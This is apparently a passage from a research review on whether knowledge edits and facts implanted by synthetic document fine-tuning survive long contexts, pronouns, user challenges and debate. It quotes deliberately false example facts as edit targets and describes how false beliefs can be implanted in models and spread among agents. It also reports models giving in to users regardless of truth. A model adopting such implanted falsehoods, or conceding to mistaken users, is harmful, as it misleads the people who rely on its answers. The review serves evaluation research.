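| Text before the question | Subject in the question | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Name | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Profile | Name | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Profile and unrelated profile | Name | 51.7 | 79.9 | 42.2 | 98.3 |
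| Dialogue | Name | 56.7 | 81.6 | 69.8 | 93.6 |
| Dialogue and unrelated exchange | Name | 58.1 | 80.5 | 48.8 | 93.4 |
| Profile | Pronoun | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Profile and unrelated profile | Pronoun | 20.2 | 37.8 | 3.2 | 92.3 |
| Dialogue | Pronoun | 27.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 | 89.5 |
| Dialogue and unrelated exchange | Pronoun | 24.9 | 41.9 | 6.6 | 88.1 |

When the question names the subject, a dialogue does about as much harm as an encyclopedia text with the same content. The scores differ by at most about one point for all four editors. So the dialogue form doesn't seem to matter, at least when someone else wrote the dialogue and nobody in it disputes the edit.

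Related text lowered ROME's score by more than 40 points and MEMIT's by almost 20. Adding unrelated text made little further difference. The second profile roughly doubled the length of the context, but ROME lost only 4 points and MEMIT about 1. With the unrelated exchange in the dialogue, ROME gained a point. The 13-billion-parameter version of the model behaved similarly, with neither editor losing more than half a point. There was one larger drop on zsRE, where MEMIT fell from 40.3 percent after one profile to 33.5 percent after two.

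### Why a profile brings back the original answer

A profile can favor the original answer without containing it. The text about the Dehkhoda Dictionary never mentions Persian, but it does mention the Tehran University Press. Results from KN, an editor that tries to find and change the individual neurons that hold a fact, show how much such hints help. KN reaches only 2.3 percent accuracy on the bare question with this model, so its scores are probably close to what the missing unedited control would have shown. Llama-2-7B-chat gave the original answer to 31.8 percent of the bare questions before any edit, while the KN-edited model gave it 50.8 percent of the time after reading the profile. The profile therefore seems to disturb the edit and also make the original answer easier to find.

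After a profile, the original answer appeared in 26.3 percent of ROME's answers, about half as often as in KN's, and in 14.5 percent of MEMIT's. ROME thus suppresses the original answer in only about half of the cases where the model would otherwise give it. Ma and colleagues also conclude, from the rising reversion scores, that the edit suppresses the old memory but doesn't erase it.

However, an edited model that loses the new answer doesn't always return to the old one. After a dialogue, 43.3 percent of ROME's answers lacked the edit target, but only 20.0 percent contained the original answer. The gap is far larger on zsRE, where accuracy after a dialogue fell from 95.9 to 15.1 percent for ROME and from 92.5 to 31.0 percent for MEMIT, while the original answer appeared in no more than 1.6 percent of cases.

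Ma and colleagues also edited GPT-J with facts that had changed between April 2021 and April 2023, and these real updates held up better than the false facts. Accuracy was 100 percent on the question alone, but when a related profile came first it fell to 84.4 percent with ROME and 80.2 percent with MEMIT. The model returned to the old answer in 6.3 percent of cases with ROME and 10.4 percent with MEMIT. The false facts were tested on a different model, so the better result may not be due to the updates being true.

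The subjects in CounterFact and zsRE are also rather obscure. Many of their Wikipedia pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, while the subjects in ordinary question-answering datasets more often get 10,000 to 100,000. Edits to popular subjects were less robust. ROME's success on reworded prompts was about 14 points below its average for subjects with many page views, and about 21 points below for subjects with many links in Wikidata. Ma and colleagues measured this only on short prompts, but if it also holds after a dialogue, the table is too optimistic for the subjects people chat about, such as the Eiffel Tower.

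### Why SERAC loses so much to unrelated text

SERAC reacts quite differently from ROME and MEMIT. Adding unrelated text to the related text lowered its score by 29 points in the profile version and 21 in the dialogue version. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the scope classifier, whose design already suggested that a long preamble could make a relevant question look irrelevant. The question itself isn't cut off, because the software shortens overlong inputs from the left. When the question contains a pronoun, the classifier apparently almost never recognizes it as relevant. After a profile, SERAC then gave the new answer in 5.3 percent of cases and the original one in 43.4 percent, almost exactly the same as KN's barely edited model.

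Ma and colleagues also claim that SERAC could match IKE if it had a perfect classifier, which seems too hopeful. If the unedited model had given all of SERAC's wrong answers after the two profiles, about half of them should contain the original answer, going by KN's results, but at most a quarter do. A better classifier wouldn't fix errors made by the counterfactual model, which may account for many of the rest. That model has only 160 million parameters and must read the same long text.

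### When the question says only "it"

People rarely repeat a full name in every message. Replacing the name with a pronoun cut ROME's accuracy after a dialogue from 56.7 to 27.1 percent and MEMIT's from 81.6 to 44.7 percent. For both methods, this loss was much larger than any caused by unrelated text.

One explanation is that these edits take effect at the subject's name, which a question like "Where is it?" doesn't contain. The model has to carry the new answer over from an earlier mention of the name in the dialogue.

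Part of the loss comes from the ordinary difficulty of working out what a pronoun refers to. The model edited with KN, which barely changed it, also gave the original answer less often when the question used a pronoun (36.1 percent of the time) than when it used the full name (47.5 percent). That is a drop of about a quarter, while ROME and MEMIT lost about half of their correct answers. Pronouns therefore seem to reduce recall of these edits roughly twice as much as recall of what the model already knew.

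Fine-tuning did surprisingly well, scoring far above ROME and MEMIT. Ma and colleagues applied FT-M to one later layer of the same model and tested 1,000 CounterFact edits. Accuracy was 100 percent on the bare question, 90.6 percent after a profile and 85.7 percent after a profile with a pronoun. Weight edits therefore do not always fail on pronouns, and the problem probably lies in tying the edit to the subject's name. However, a model that gives the new answer to every question would also score well on this test. Rosati and colleagues found that some articles from fine-tuned models repeated the edit target wherever a noun would fit. Ruling this out would require ending the same histories with questions about other facts.

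Several remedies helped ROME on the same kind of questions:

| Change to ROME | After a profile (%) | After a profile, with a pronoun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 21.0 |
| Related texts, unrelated texts and dialogues added to the sampled openings | 71.8 | 29.0 |
| The edited model rewrites questions that contain a pronoun | 62.6 | 36.8 |
| The edited model first works out which fact the question needs | 62.1 | 45.2 |
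| Another model, GLM-4, does this instead | 74.0 | 67.0 |

Adding openings of up to 100 tokens recovered 16 points after a profile, which suggests that ROME's usual openings are too short and too bland for the edit to work well in real text. The added openings recovered only half as much for pronouns, where GLM-4 helped far more, probably because its output repeats the subject's name right before the answer. The edited model did this task less well, either because it is a weaker model or because the edit had damaged it.

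### A single related word is enough

All of these tests added the unrelated material to a related profile or dialogue. Perhaps any text would do as much harm in the first 300 words, and the next 300 add no more. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared related and random text directly, but with only one sentence of at most 20 words before the question.

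Their dataset, CHED, builds on CounterFact. For each edit, they collected entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the original answer or the new answer, and favored those that were rare in the collection and close in meaning. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence using each one. For example, if an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, the sentence might mention the iPhone. An edit passes only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens, contains the new answer and not the original one. This is stricter than Ma and colleagues' accuracy measure, which doesn't require the original answer to be absent.

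Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and with their own editor, CoRE, and measured these success rates in percent:

| The sentence before the question contains | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| (no sentence) | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Something linked to the new answer | 88.0 | 93.2 |
| Something linked to the subject | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Something linked to the original answer | 72.7 | 83.1 |
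| The original answer itself | 46.4 | 55.4 |

These sentences are about equally long, so length can't explain the differences. The closer the sentence comes to the original answer, the more often the edit fails. Even the linked word alone lowered MEMIT's success to 73.2 percent in a similar run, about as much as the full sentence did. Common words such as "English" did much less harm than rare words that belong to one particular answer.

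In a separate comparison with ten-token outputs, MEMIT succeeded in 86.5 percent of cases after a sentence linked to the original answer, 88.2 percent when a random word replaced the linked one, and 92.4 percent after a completely random sentence. These results support reading Ma and colleagues' table as showing that related content causes most of the damage to edits.

The ten-token results also offer rare evidence of when the original answer returns. With the same kind of sentence, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5 percent over 10 tokens but 72.7 percent over 50. If the two runs differ only in output length, the original answer first appeared after the tenth token in at least 13.8 percent of cases. For sentences linked to the new answer, the two rates are almost the same, at 88.7 and 88.0 percent. So a related word early in the context may not change the model's first few words, but it can bring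 the original answer back a sentence later. Some of these late appearances could be harmless, for instance if the model writes that Cook left Apple for Amazon.

CoRE changes what the editor trains on. MEMIT's sampled openings start with words like "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the edited fact. CoRE uses openings made from the subject, the original answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty to the search for the new value vector:

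$$\mathcal L_{prefix}=\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ when the prompt starts with opening $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included, $D$ is the size of a hidden state, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the hidden states are nearly the same for every opening. Park and colleagues introduced it after finding that a MEMIT edit makes these states differ more than before. CoRE recovered about 10 of the 18 points that MEMIT lost because of sentences linked to the original answer. *SUIT* (2025), a later weight editor, also outperforms its baselines on CHED.

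The CHED experiments also cast doubt on IKE's lead in the earlier table. Park and colleagues left IKE out of their main comparison because, with 1,000 edits and under their strict rule, it succeeded in at most 1 percent of cases. Ma and colleagues tested one edit at a time and accepted answers that also contained the original answer, so IKE's 93 percent after a dialogue may depend heavily on those two choices.

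### Text from the user

Chat models mark each piece of a conversation as coming from the user or from the assistant. Park and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same sentence in two ways. It either came as plain text in front of the statement to complete, or as a user's message, with the statement to complete at the start of the assistant's reply. These are the success rates in percent, with outputs of ten tokens:

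| Editor | Linked to original answer, plain text | Linked to original answer, user's message | Random sentence, plain text | Random sentence, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5 | 73.9 | 92.4 | 87.4 |
| PMET | 66.0 | 54.2 | 71.8 | 66.2 |
| CoRE | 93.8 | 84.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| EMMET | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 93.3 |

PMET and EMMET are methods related to MEMIT. The change barely affected EMMET's results, but an editor that forces the new answer into everything will look stable, and EMMET often changed facts it should have left alone. Its edits also badly damaged the model, whose average score on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9 to 7.4.

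For the other three, the user's message did more harm than plain text, especially if it mentioned something linked to the original answer. Park and colleagues suspect that training on user preferences makes chat models attend too much to what users write, and their attention measurements fit this. In MEMIT-edited models, the linked word received the most attention of any word in the sentence in 59 percent of plain-text cases and 70 percent of user messages. The unedited model showed a similar shift, from 62 to 69 percent, so the edit didn't cause it.

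Park and colleagues describe the comparison as user against assistant, but the plain-text version has no chat markers, and they never put the sentence in an assistant's turn. Some of the loss could therefore come from the chat format itself. Random sentences in a user's message lowered MEMIT's score by 5 points, which gives a rough estimate of the format's effect. Linked sentences lowered it by nearly 13, leaving around 8 points for the combination of related content and the user's role.

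This might mean that Ma and colleagues' dialogues were too easy a test. Their printed examples present each dialogue as one long text, with ordinary words marking the speakers. If the models didn't receive the dialogues as real chat turns, a real conversation with the same content could weaken the edits more than the table shows. Users may also dispute the answer, and according to *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), edited answers get worse with each such challenge.

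### Preferences over ten turns

*Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing test, a conversation with only unrelated material in it, for models with users' preferences edited into their weights. In one example, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic restaurants on a trip to Thailand, where many dishes contain peanuts. The edit uses "restaurants" as the subject and "peanut-free" as the target. To make the edit work for differently worded questions, the editor can train on a small cluster of synonyms for both. Three synonyms gave most of the benefit.

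Huang and colleagues preceded the question with up to ten turns from real conversations between other people and chatbots. The edited model's context did not include the preference. An unedited comparison model received the preference as text, then the same kind of unrelated turns, then the question. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer showed any awareness of the preference.

The edited models kept a high rate of awareness through all ten turns, while the rate with prompting fell below 20 percent by the eighth. The result for the edited models agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that unrelated conversation weakens weight edits little. In this test, no related profile had weakened the edit beforehand.

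The test is easier for weight edits than it looks, because a preference usually doesn't replace an earlier answer. Before the edit, the model knew nothing about this user's allergy, so it had no old fact to return to, and none of the unrelated turns could hint at one. The judge also passes any answer that shows some sign of awareness, so a model could pass by writing "peanut-free" and then recommending a restaurant known for its peanut sauce. Huang and colleagues did no human evaluation.

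The test also made prompting harder than it would be in many products, because the comparison model got the preference only once, at the start. An application can store the preference and add it to every request, or retrieve it when it seems relevant. Huang and colleagues didn't test retrieval, partly because their dataset was too small, and they cite earlier work in which retrieval had the same trouble over many turns. They also acknowledge that prompting may already work well in short conversations.

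Differences between the tests could explain why prompting collapses here when IKE scored 93 percent after a dialogue in Ma and colleagues' test. IKE puts worked examples before the new fact, and the question asks for that fact directly. The question about Thai restaurants doesn't mention allergies, so the model has to notice by itself that something from many turns ago is relevant. Ten turns of real conversation can also be much longer than a few hundred words. Finding out how far back an in-context fact can be before the model stops using it would take tests that vary only the distance.

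Nobody seems to have tested edited preferences under two hard conditions at once, a long conversation and talk that bears on the edit. An example would be the user with the allergy spending ten turns discussing satay recipes for a friend. *PersonaEdit* (2026) tests edited preferences with multiple-choice questions, and it lists long dialogue, continual interaction and changing preferences among the things it doesn't cover. It also finds that editing and retrieval complement each other, so a product may not have to choose between them.

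### Group chats

A conversation can also help an edited fact last. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, placed a persuasive agent with an edited fact in a group chat with unedited agents. The other agents adopted the edited fact more often as the number of turns increased. Some agents stored the chat history and retrieved it later, and the fact continued to influence their answers after the chat ended. Their records now held the fact as text, so undoing the original edit wouldn't remove it.

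## Corrected facts and politicians' stances challenged turn after turn

In 38 percent of the live conversations that Ma and colleagues studied, an edited model went back to its original answer while a simulated user asked about related matters. Two benchmarks test edits more bluntly, with a user who repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. The user is wrong to object in HalluEditBench, which replaces a model's mistakes with true answers, but right in FOE (Factual Opinion Editing with Evidence), which installs false ones.

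### Ten turns of "your answer is wrong"

An edit can correct a fact only if the model had it wrong, and the usual datasets don't check this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that Llama2-7B answered 37 to 61 percent of the questions in three common datasets correctly before any edit. To build HalluEditBench, they took 143,557 triples on 26 topics from Wikidata, dropped those with more than one right answer, turned the rest into questions, and kept the ones that a model answered wrongly, so every unedited model scores zero. That left 12,619 mistakes for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B, of which the benchmark uses about 2,000 per model. Editing methods also score lower on this benchmark. FT-M, which gets nearly 100 percent on the three common datasets, corrected only about 60 percent of the mistakes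 of Llama2-7B and Mistral.

Llama3-8B mistakenly named Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and the edit is meant to change its answer to El Cerro del Aripo. In the robustness test, the edited model first answers the open question. The user then says that the answer is wrong, asks whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point, and demands a "Yes" or a "No". This repeats for up to ten turns. The score at turn zero is accuracy on the open question, and the score at each later turn is the percentage of "Yes" answers.

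Huang and colleagues plot the results as curves for seven editors: ROME, MEMIT, FT-M, GRACE, FT-L (constrained fine-tuning), LoRA (which trains small extra matrices beside the original weights) and ICE (which only states the new fact in the prompt). On Llama2-7B, all seven curves fall sharply over successive turns. The curves for ROME, MEMIT and FT-M stay almost level for ten turns on Llama3-8B and Mistral, as does FT-L's on Mistral. ICE and GRACE did best on the open question but held up poorly under challenge. Both leave the original parameters unchanged, which Huang and colleagues see as a possible weakness, though LoRA's edits weren't robust either.

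GRACE's poor result probably has little to do with being contradicted, since a harmless one-line instruction was already enough to make it fail in Yang and colleagues' tests. In HalluEditBench, it also did worse than the unedited model on every type of reworded question, including yes-or-no questions with no objection. The objection matters more for ICE, because the new fact is only text in the prompt, alongside the user's denial.

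Even the level curves are weaker evidence of persistence than they look, because a model can score well after a failed edit. If the model still answers "Pierrepont Hill", the user's objection is correct and the follow-up question names the right mountain. A model that accepts the correction then says "Yes", which is scored as defending the edit. Huang and colleagues don't mention excluding such cases, which would make up about 40 percent of the conversations for FT-M on Mistral.

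Repeating the same question ten times is also a mild test once the model has said "Yes", because it can copy its last answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found this kind of anchoring in unedited models. When the researchers asked again without any challenge, models that had given an answer they rarely chose stuck to it far more often than fresh attempts would predict.

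Some of the editors with level curves also changed answers unrelated to the edit, which can make an edit look stable. On Llama3-8B and Mistral, ROME and MEMIT preserved fewer than 40 percent of the answers to unrelated questions about the same subjects, such as what the capital of Trinidad and Tobago is. FT-M on Mistral is the most convincing case of persistence, because it preserved about 80 percent of the unrelated answers.

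The falling curves are hard to interpret because a "No" might mean that the model has gone back to Pierrepont Hill, that it would now name a third mountain, or that it is just giving in to the user. Huang and Zhang measured the last possibility by asking the same yes-or-no question in two opposite phrasings. A model that is consistent answers "Yes" to one and "No" to the other, so any surplus of "No" is a bias toward the word. On moral questions, pressure from the user clearly shifted answers toward "No" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and challenge and toward "Yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26 points. On arithmetic questions, the shift was smaller when the user merely disputed the answer, as in HalluEditBench, than when the user stated an opposing view.

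HalluEditBench already contains a question that would help show whether a challenged model has returned to its original answer. Its test for rewordings includes "Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?", where the right answer is "No". If the model says "No" to both Pierrepont Hill and the correct mountain after a challenge, it hasn't returned to its original answer. The robustness test uses only questions whose right answer is "Yes".

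### Stances and the evidence for them

FOE, the benchmark in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, tests edits to facts about what politicians think. Cao, Yin and colleagues took 2,178 stances of 261 public figures on 19 kinds of issue from OnTheIssues, a website that records positions based on speeches, votes and policy decisions. Each edit reverses one stance, from support to opposition or vice versa. The researchers kept only stances that the models could recall before editing, so a model that returns to its original answer is reverting to something it already knew. In HalluEditBench, the original answer is a mistake, and may be a guess that the model would not repeat.

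People who ask about a politician's views usually get reasons along with the answer, and the scoring takes this into account. GPT-4.1 gives each answer a score from 0 to 2:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't clearly state the edited stance |
| 1 | States it without evidence, with unsourced evidence, or with evidence against it |
| 2 | States it and cites sourced evidence that supports it |

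The judge ignores whether the evidence is true. It could hardly be, since the edited stance is false.

A model can lose an edit within a single reply by stating the edited stance and then arguing against it. One ROME edit changes Kamala Harris's stance to support for an absolute right to gun ownership. Mistral-7B's answer gives this stance in its first sentence, calls it "a bit misleading" in the next, and then describes her as co-author of a bill against assault weapons, although no user had objected. After the same edit, Llama-3.1-8B's answer gives only the edited stance, so it contains no contradiction. Whether a longer answer would have contained one is unknown.

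Edited models apparently still contain the original knowledge, which can supply such evidence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* uses a small set of edited facts to train a sparse mask on the weights of edited models, and the mask also restores original answers for edited facts outside that set.

Both gun-ownership answers get a 1, so an average near 1 can't show how often an edited model undercuts itself. A pair of multiple-choice tests gives a better idea. After a ROME edit, Llama-3.1-8B chose the edited stance 94.5 percent of the time when it could reply only with a letter, but only 33.0 percent of its answers passed when it had to discuss the evidence first. FT-M fell from 81.7 to 9.1 percent and LoRA from 60.6 to 1.0. The second test also fails answers whose discussion names no sources, which accounts for an unknown part of the drop. Still, writing a few sentences of analysis seems to make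 the model much less likely to keep the edited stance.

### One challenge

FOE's persistence question says that the original stance is well documented and asks why the model is suggesting the opposite. It arrives as the first message, before the model has suggested anything. These are the average scores on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Edit | Efficacy (0–2) | Persistence (0–2) | Answers that kept the stance when challenged (%) |
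|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 45–91 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 0.48 | 24–48 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 43–86 |
| ROME, target includes evidence | 1.64 | 1.21 | 60–100 |
| FT-M, target includes evidence | 1.90 | 0.67 | 33–67 |

The last column follows from the scoring. If a share $p$ of the answers keep the edited stance, each of those scores 1 or 2 and the rest score 0, so the average $m$ must satisfy

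$$p \le m \le 2p$$

ROME's 0.91 could mean that 91 percent of answers survived, if every surviving answer was a bare statement, or about 45 percent, if every one came with good evidence.

FT-M's score fell by about half after one challenge, while ROME's and LoRA's fell little. But when asked about the same politician's other stances, the LoRA-edited model averaged 0.04, compared with 1.73 for the unedited model. By the same inequality, at most 4 percent of its answers gave the right stance. ROME did hardly better, at 0.08. Both edits may therefore look stable only because they change the model's answers well beyond the edited stance.

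Cao and colleagues also tried edits whose target includes supporting evidence as well as the stance. These generally scored higher under a challenge (1.21 against 0.91 for ROME), but the score gives an extra point for evidence, and the two ranges in the table overlap. If plain ROME's surviving answers mostly stated the stance without evidence, and those from the evidence edits mostly included it, then plain ROME kept the stance in around nine of ten answers and the evidence version in six or seven. Adding evidence would then have made the answers more persuasive but the edit less stable. On Mistral, the average rose only slightly for ROME (from 0.98 to 1.05) and did not rise for FT-M (0.66 without evidence, 0.65 with it). Reporting how many answers fell into each category would settle this.

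Members of the research team checked the judge's scores by hand on 200 edits and agreed with at least 95 percent of them. They checked only the scores for the unchallenged question, not the persistence scores.

### A second challenge

A smaller experiment puts the challenge into a conversation. On 200 examples, the user asks about the stance, disputes the answer, and then disputes it again in other words. Cao and colleagues ran this only for the edits with evidence in the target. The table adds their scores for the same type of challenge sent as a first message, which come from the full benchmark:

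| Model and edit | Challenge as first message | Turn 1: question | Turn 2: challenge | Turn 3: second challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 1.21 | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FT-M | 0.67 | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 0.65 | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, almost none of the answers kept the edited stance after the second challenge. On Mistral, between a quarter and a little over half still did. Cao and colleagues report that the decline grows with the number of turns. They suggest that editors train on single, unchallenged questions, so a hostile conversation is unlike anything the edit was fitted to, and that the models' tendency to agree with users makes the decline worse.

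One extra turn before the challenge had no consistent effect, judging by a rough comparison of the first column with turn 2. The challenge is much the same in both, and only its place in the conversation differs. On Llama, the score was about half as high when the challenge came after an earlier question and answer. On Mistral, the earlier exchange made no difference to ROME and seems to have helped FT-M, perhaps because the model could see its own earlier answer and repeated it. The 200 examples were slightly easier than the full set, but only by a few hundredths of a point on the opening question, too little to explain these gaps.

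The result of the second challenge on Llama is harder to dismiss. With ROME, a score of 0.65 means that at least 65 of the 200 answers survived the first challenge, but almost none survived the second. The chance of the model giving way must therefore have risen from at most two thirds to nearly one. Unedited models don't usually show this pattern. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) put seven of them under pressure that increased each turn. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right, a model that had not yet conceded was most likely to do so at the first challenge.

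This might mean that repeated challenges weaken an edit in a way that they don't weaken other knowledge. The wording of the challenges might also explain it. In the printed example, the second challenge refers to "extensive coverage" of Donald Trump's opposition to abortion rights and adds that he supported significant restrictions. That is a new claim about evidence, and Basta and colleagues found that citing a source made five of their seven models more likely to concede than plain disagreement did. Reversing the order of the two challenges in half of the examples would show how much the wording contributes.

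### Is it the turns or the pressure?

HalluEditBench and FOE both add a challenge with every turn. By turn three of FOE, the conversation is longer, the user has objected twice, the original stance has appeared twice in the user's messages, and the model may already have conceded once. Any of these could explain why the edit holds less often, and a concession at turn two makes another at turn three very likely. Showing that edits decay with the number of turns requires a comparison with conversations of the same length in which nobody objects.

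Neither benchmark has a neutral-user control, but researchers have run such controls on unedited models. Basta and colleagues had a neutral user ask the model up to three times to double-check its answer. The models abandoned a correct answer in 0 to 21 percent of these conversations, so repeated questioning alone can make a model give up a correct answer. Every model did so more often under pressure. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct ones in 96 to 100 percent of conversations, compared with 4 percent with the neutral user. The two GPT-6 models gave them up in at most 25 percent.

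The Llama figure makes it hard to interpret FOE as a test of editing. If an unedited Llama model abandons nearly every correct answer under pressure, a smaller model in the same family may abandon nearly every edited answer for reasons unrelated to the edit. FOE lacks a basic control that would challenge the unedited model's original stances with equally confident claims that the opposite is well documented.

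Other controls differ in what they hold fixed. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a message that thanks the model and asks it to confirm or revise its assessment, which could still hint that something is wrong. Huang and Zhang delete the user's objection and leave every other character of the conversation unchanged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) sometimes hides the model's first answer before asking again, a method that could test how much an earlier "Yes" or concession affects later answers. Extra text can matter too. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), 19.7 percent of initially correct answers changed after a control for length alone.

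The closest thing to a neutral control for edited models is the unrelated conversation in the previous section, which did little harm to weight edits. This suggests that pressure is the main cause here, although those experiments used different models and edits.

Comparing an edited fact with an unedited one is also fair only if the model is about equally sure of both. Huang and Zhang estimated certainty by asking each question 21 times. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own attempts were split than when they all agreed. So if an edit made "Rome" only slightly more likely than "Paris", an objection would easily change the model's answer, even if editing didn't weaken the fact in any other way. Neither benchmark measures how much more likely the new answer is than the old one before the user objects.

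The two benchmarks also apply different kinds of pressure, which may be why they seem to disagree about Llama. ROME's edits stayed almost level through ten challenges on Llama3-8B in HalluEditBench, but ROME edits with evidence in the target collapsed after two on Llama-3.1-8B in FOE. The HalluEditBench user says only that the answer is wrong and then mentions the edit target, while the FOE user states the original answer and claims it is widely known. Huang and Zhang found that these are separate weaknesses, since across ten models, how easily a model gave in to a stated opposing view had almost no correlation with how easily it gave in to a bare objection. *SAKE* (2025) tests edited models with both kinds of pressure, using one prompt that casts doubt on the new answer and another that suggests the old answer is correct. Its editor, which steers the model's internal activations, held up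 better than ROME or a fact stated in the prompt.

HalluEditBench and FOE also differ in what counts as a good result. A model that holds firm in HalluEditBench is resisting a user who is wrong, while one that holds firm in FOE is defending a falsehood against a user who is right, and most people would want a deployed chatbot to give in there. Of the seven models Basta and colleagues tested, only the two GPT-6 models conceded much more readily to a correct user than to a mistaken one. A model with that ability could keep its corrected facts for ten turns and drop its false stances after one, regardless of how well the edits were made. Testing true and false edits under identical challenges, with neutral turns for comparison, would show how much of the persistence comes from the edit.

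## Facts implanted by training on synthetic documents, tested in debate

Synthetic document fine-tuning provides the strongest evidence so far that an implanted fact can survive a hostile conversation. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one per copy of the model, and had a second language model argue against each fact. The models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept affirming the implanted facts. When a system prompt supplied the facts instead, the model often stopped affirming them, and AlphaEdit consistently did badly.

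### From an invented world to 40,000 documents

ROME needs only a subject, a relation and a new object, whereas SDF starts from what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true. One universe context is about the August 2022 vote on abortion rights in Kansas. Voters actually rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but in the invented version they pass it by 52 to 48 percent. In this version, the amendment passes because of high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban takes effect immediately as a result.

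These details matter because a bare false fact leaves a lot open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, would a year on Earth still be as long? The universe context can settle such questions in advance, so that thousands of documents agree with each other. The rest of the pipeline works like this:

1. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the fact, and then comes up with specific documents of each kind.
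2. It writes the documents, which are about 500 tokens long on average, then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and mix the 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
4. They fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict the next token of the mixture, as in pretraining, but don't train it to predict the tag.

The tag and the web texts are meant to stop the model from bringing up the fact where it is irrelevant. Without them, a model trained on a false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. Even with both, the models mention the implanted topic somewhat more often than the unedited model. This matters for persistence because a model that repeats the implanted fact everywhere will also repeat it under pressure.

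Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the fact in a task or an estimate. This fits the earlier finding that a model can tie a fact to the wording of a single passage. Stating the fact clearly and consistently also helped, but attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference.

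SDF is expensive compared with other edits. Generating 20 million tokens of documents cost about \$80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or \$16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, and the researchers still had to train a 70-billion-parameter model on them. But the implanted answers typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and for the more plausible facts, 2,000 documents repeated over several epochs worked as well as 40,000. For one implausible fact, about a programming convention, the same reduction lowered belief on open questions from 80 to 50 percent. Despite the cost, Apollo Research has used SDF "quite a bit", with changes to the standard recipe, according to its *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*.

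### Four kinds of false fact

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicts them:

| Class | Facts | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge rules it out |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge contradicts it on closer inspection |
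| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | The training data report the opposite |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

The last class can't test reversion, because the model never learned what really happened. Only the 19 facts in the other classes bear on persistence. The printed list for the last class includes the June 2025 attack on lawmakers in Minnesota, which did take place, so the list may give the true version by mistake.

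The probability that the unedited model gives to a false fact predicts fairly well how deeply SDF will implant it. When measured with multiple-choice questions that listed the true and the false answer, this probability accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation between facts ($r^2$ near 0.6) on most measures of belief. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 gave weak predictions. If the same holds for one-word edits, moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome should be much harder than changing a golfer's career, because almost all the training text about the tower puts it in Paris.

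### Three rounds of argument

The debate has four turns. The user's side first asks an open question about the fact, and then Claude Sonnet 4 raises three challenges. It is instructed to point out contradictions and convince the model that the fact is false. A language model judges the outcome by comparing the answer with descriptions of the true and the invented world.

To give prompting a fair chance, Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and rewrote each one as a subject with an old and a new object.

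In debate, SDF models kept their implanted facts in most classes and often tried to convince the opponent, citing details from the universe context. Prompted models often abandoned their facts. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numerical rates.

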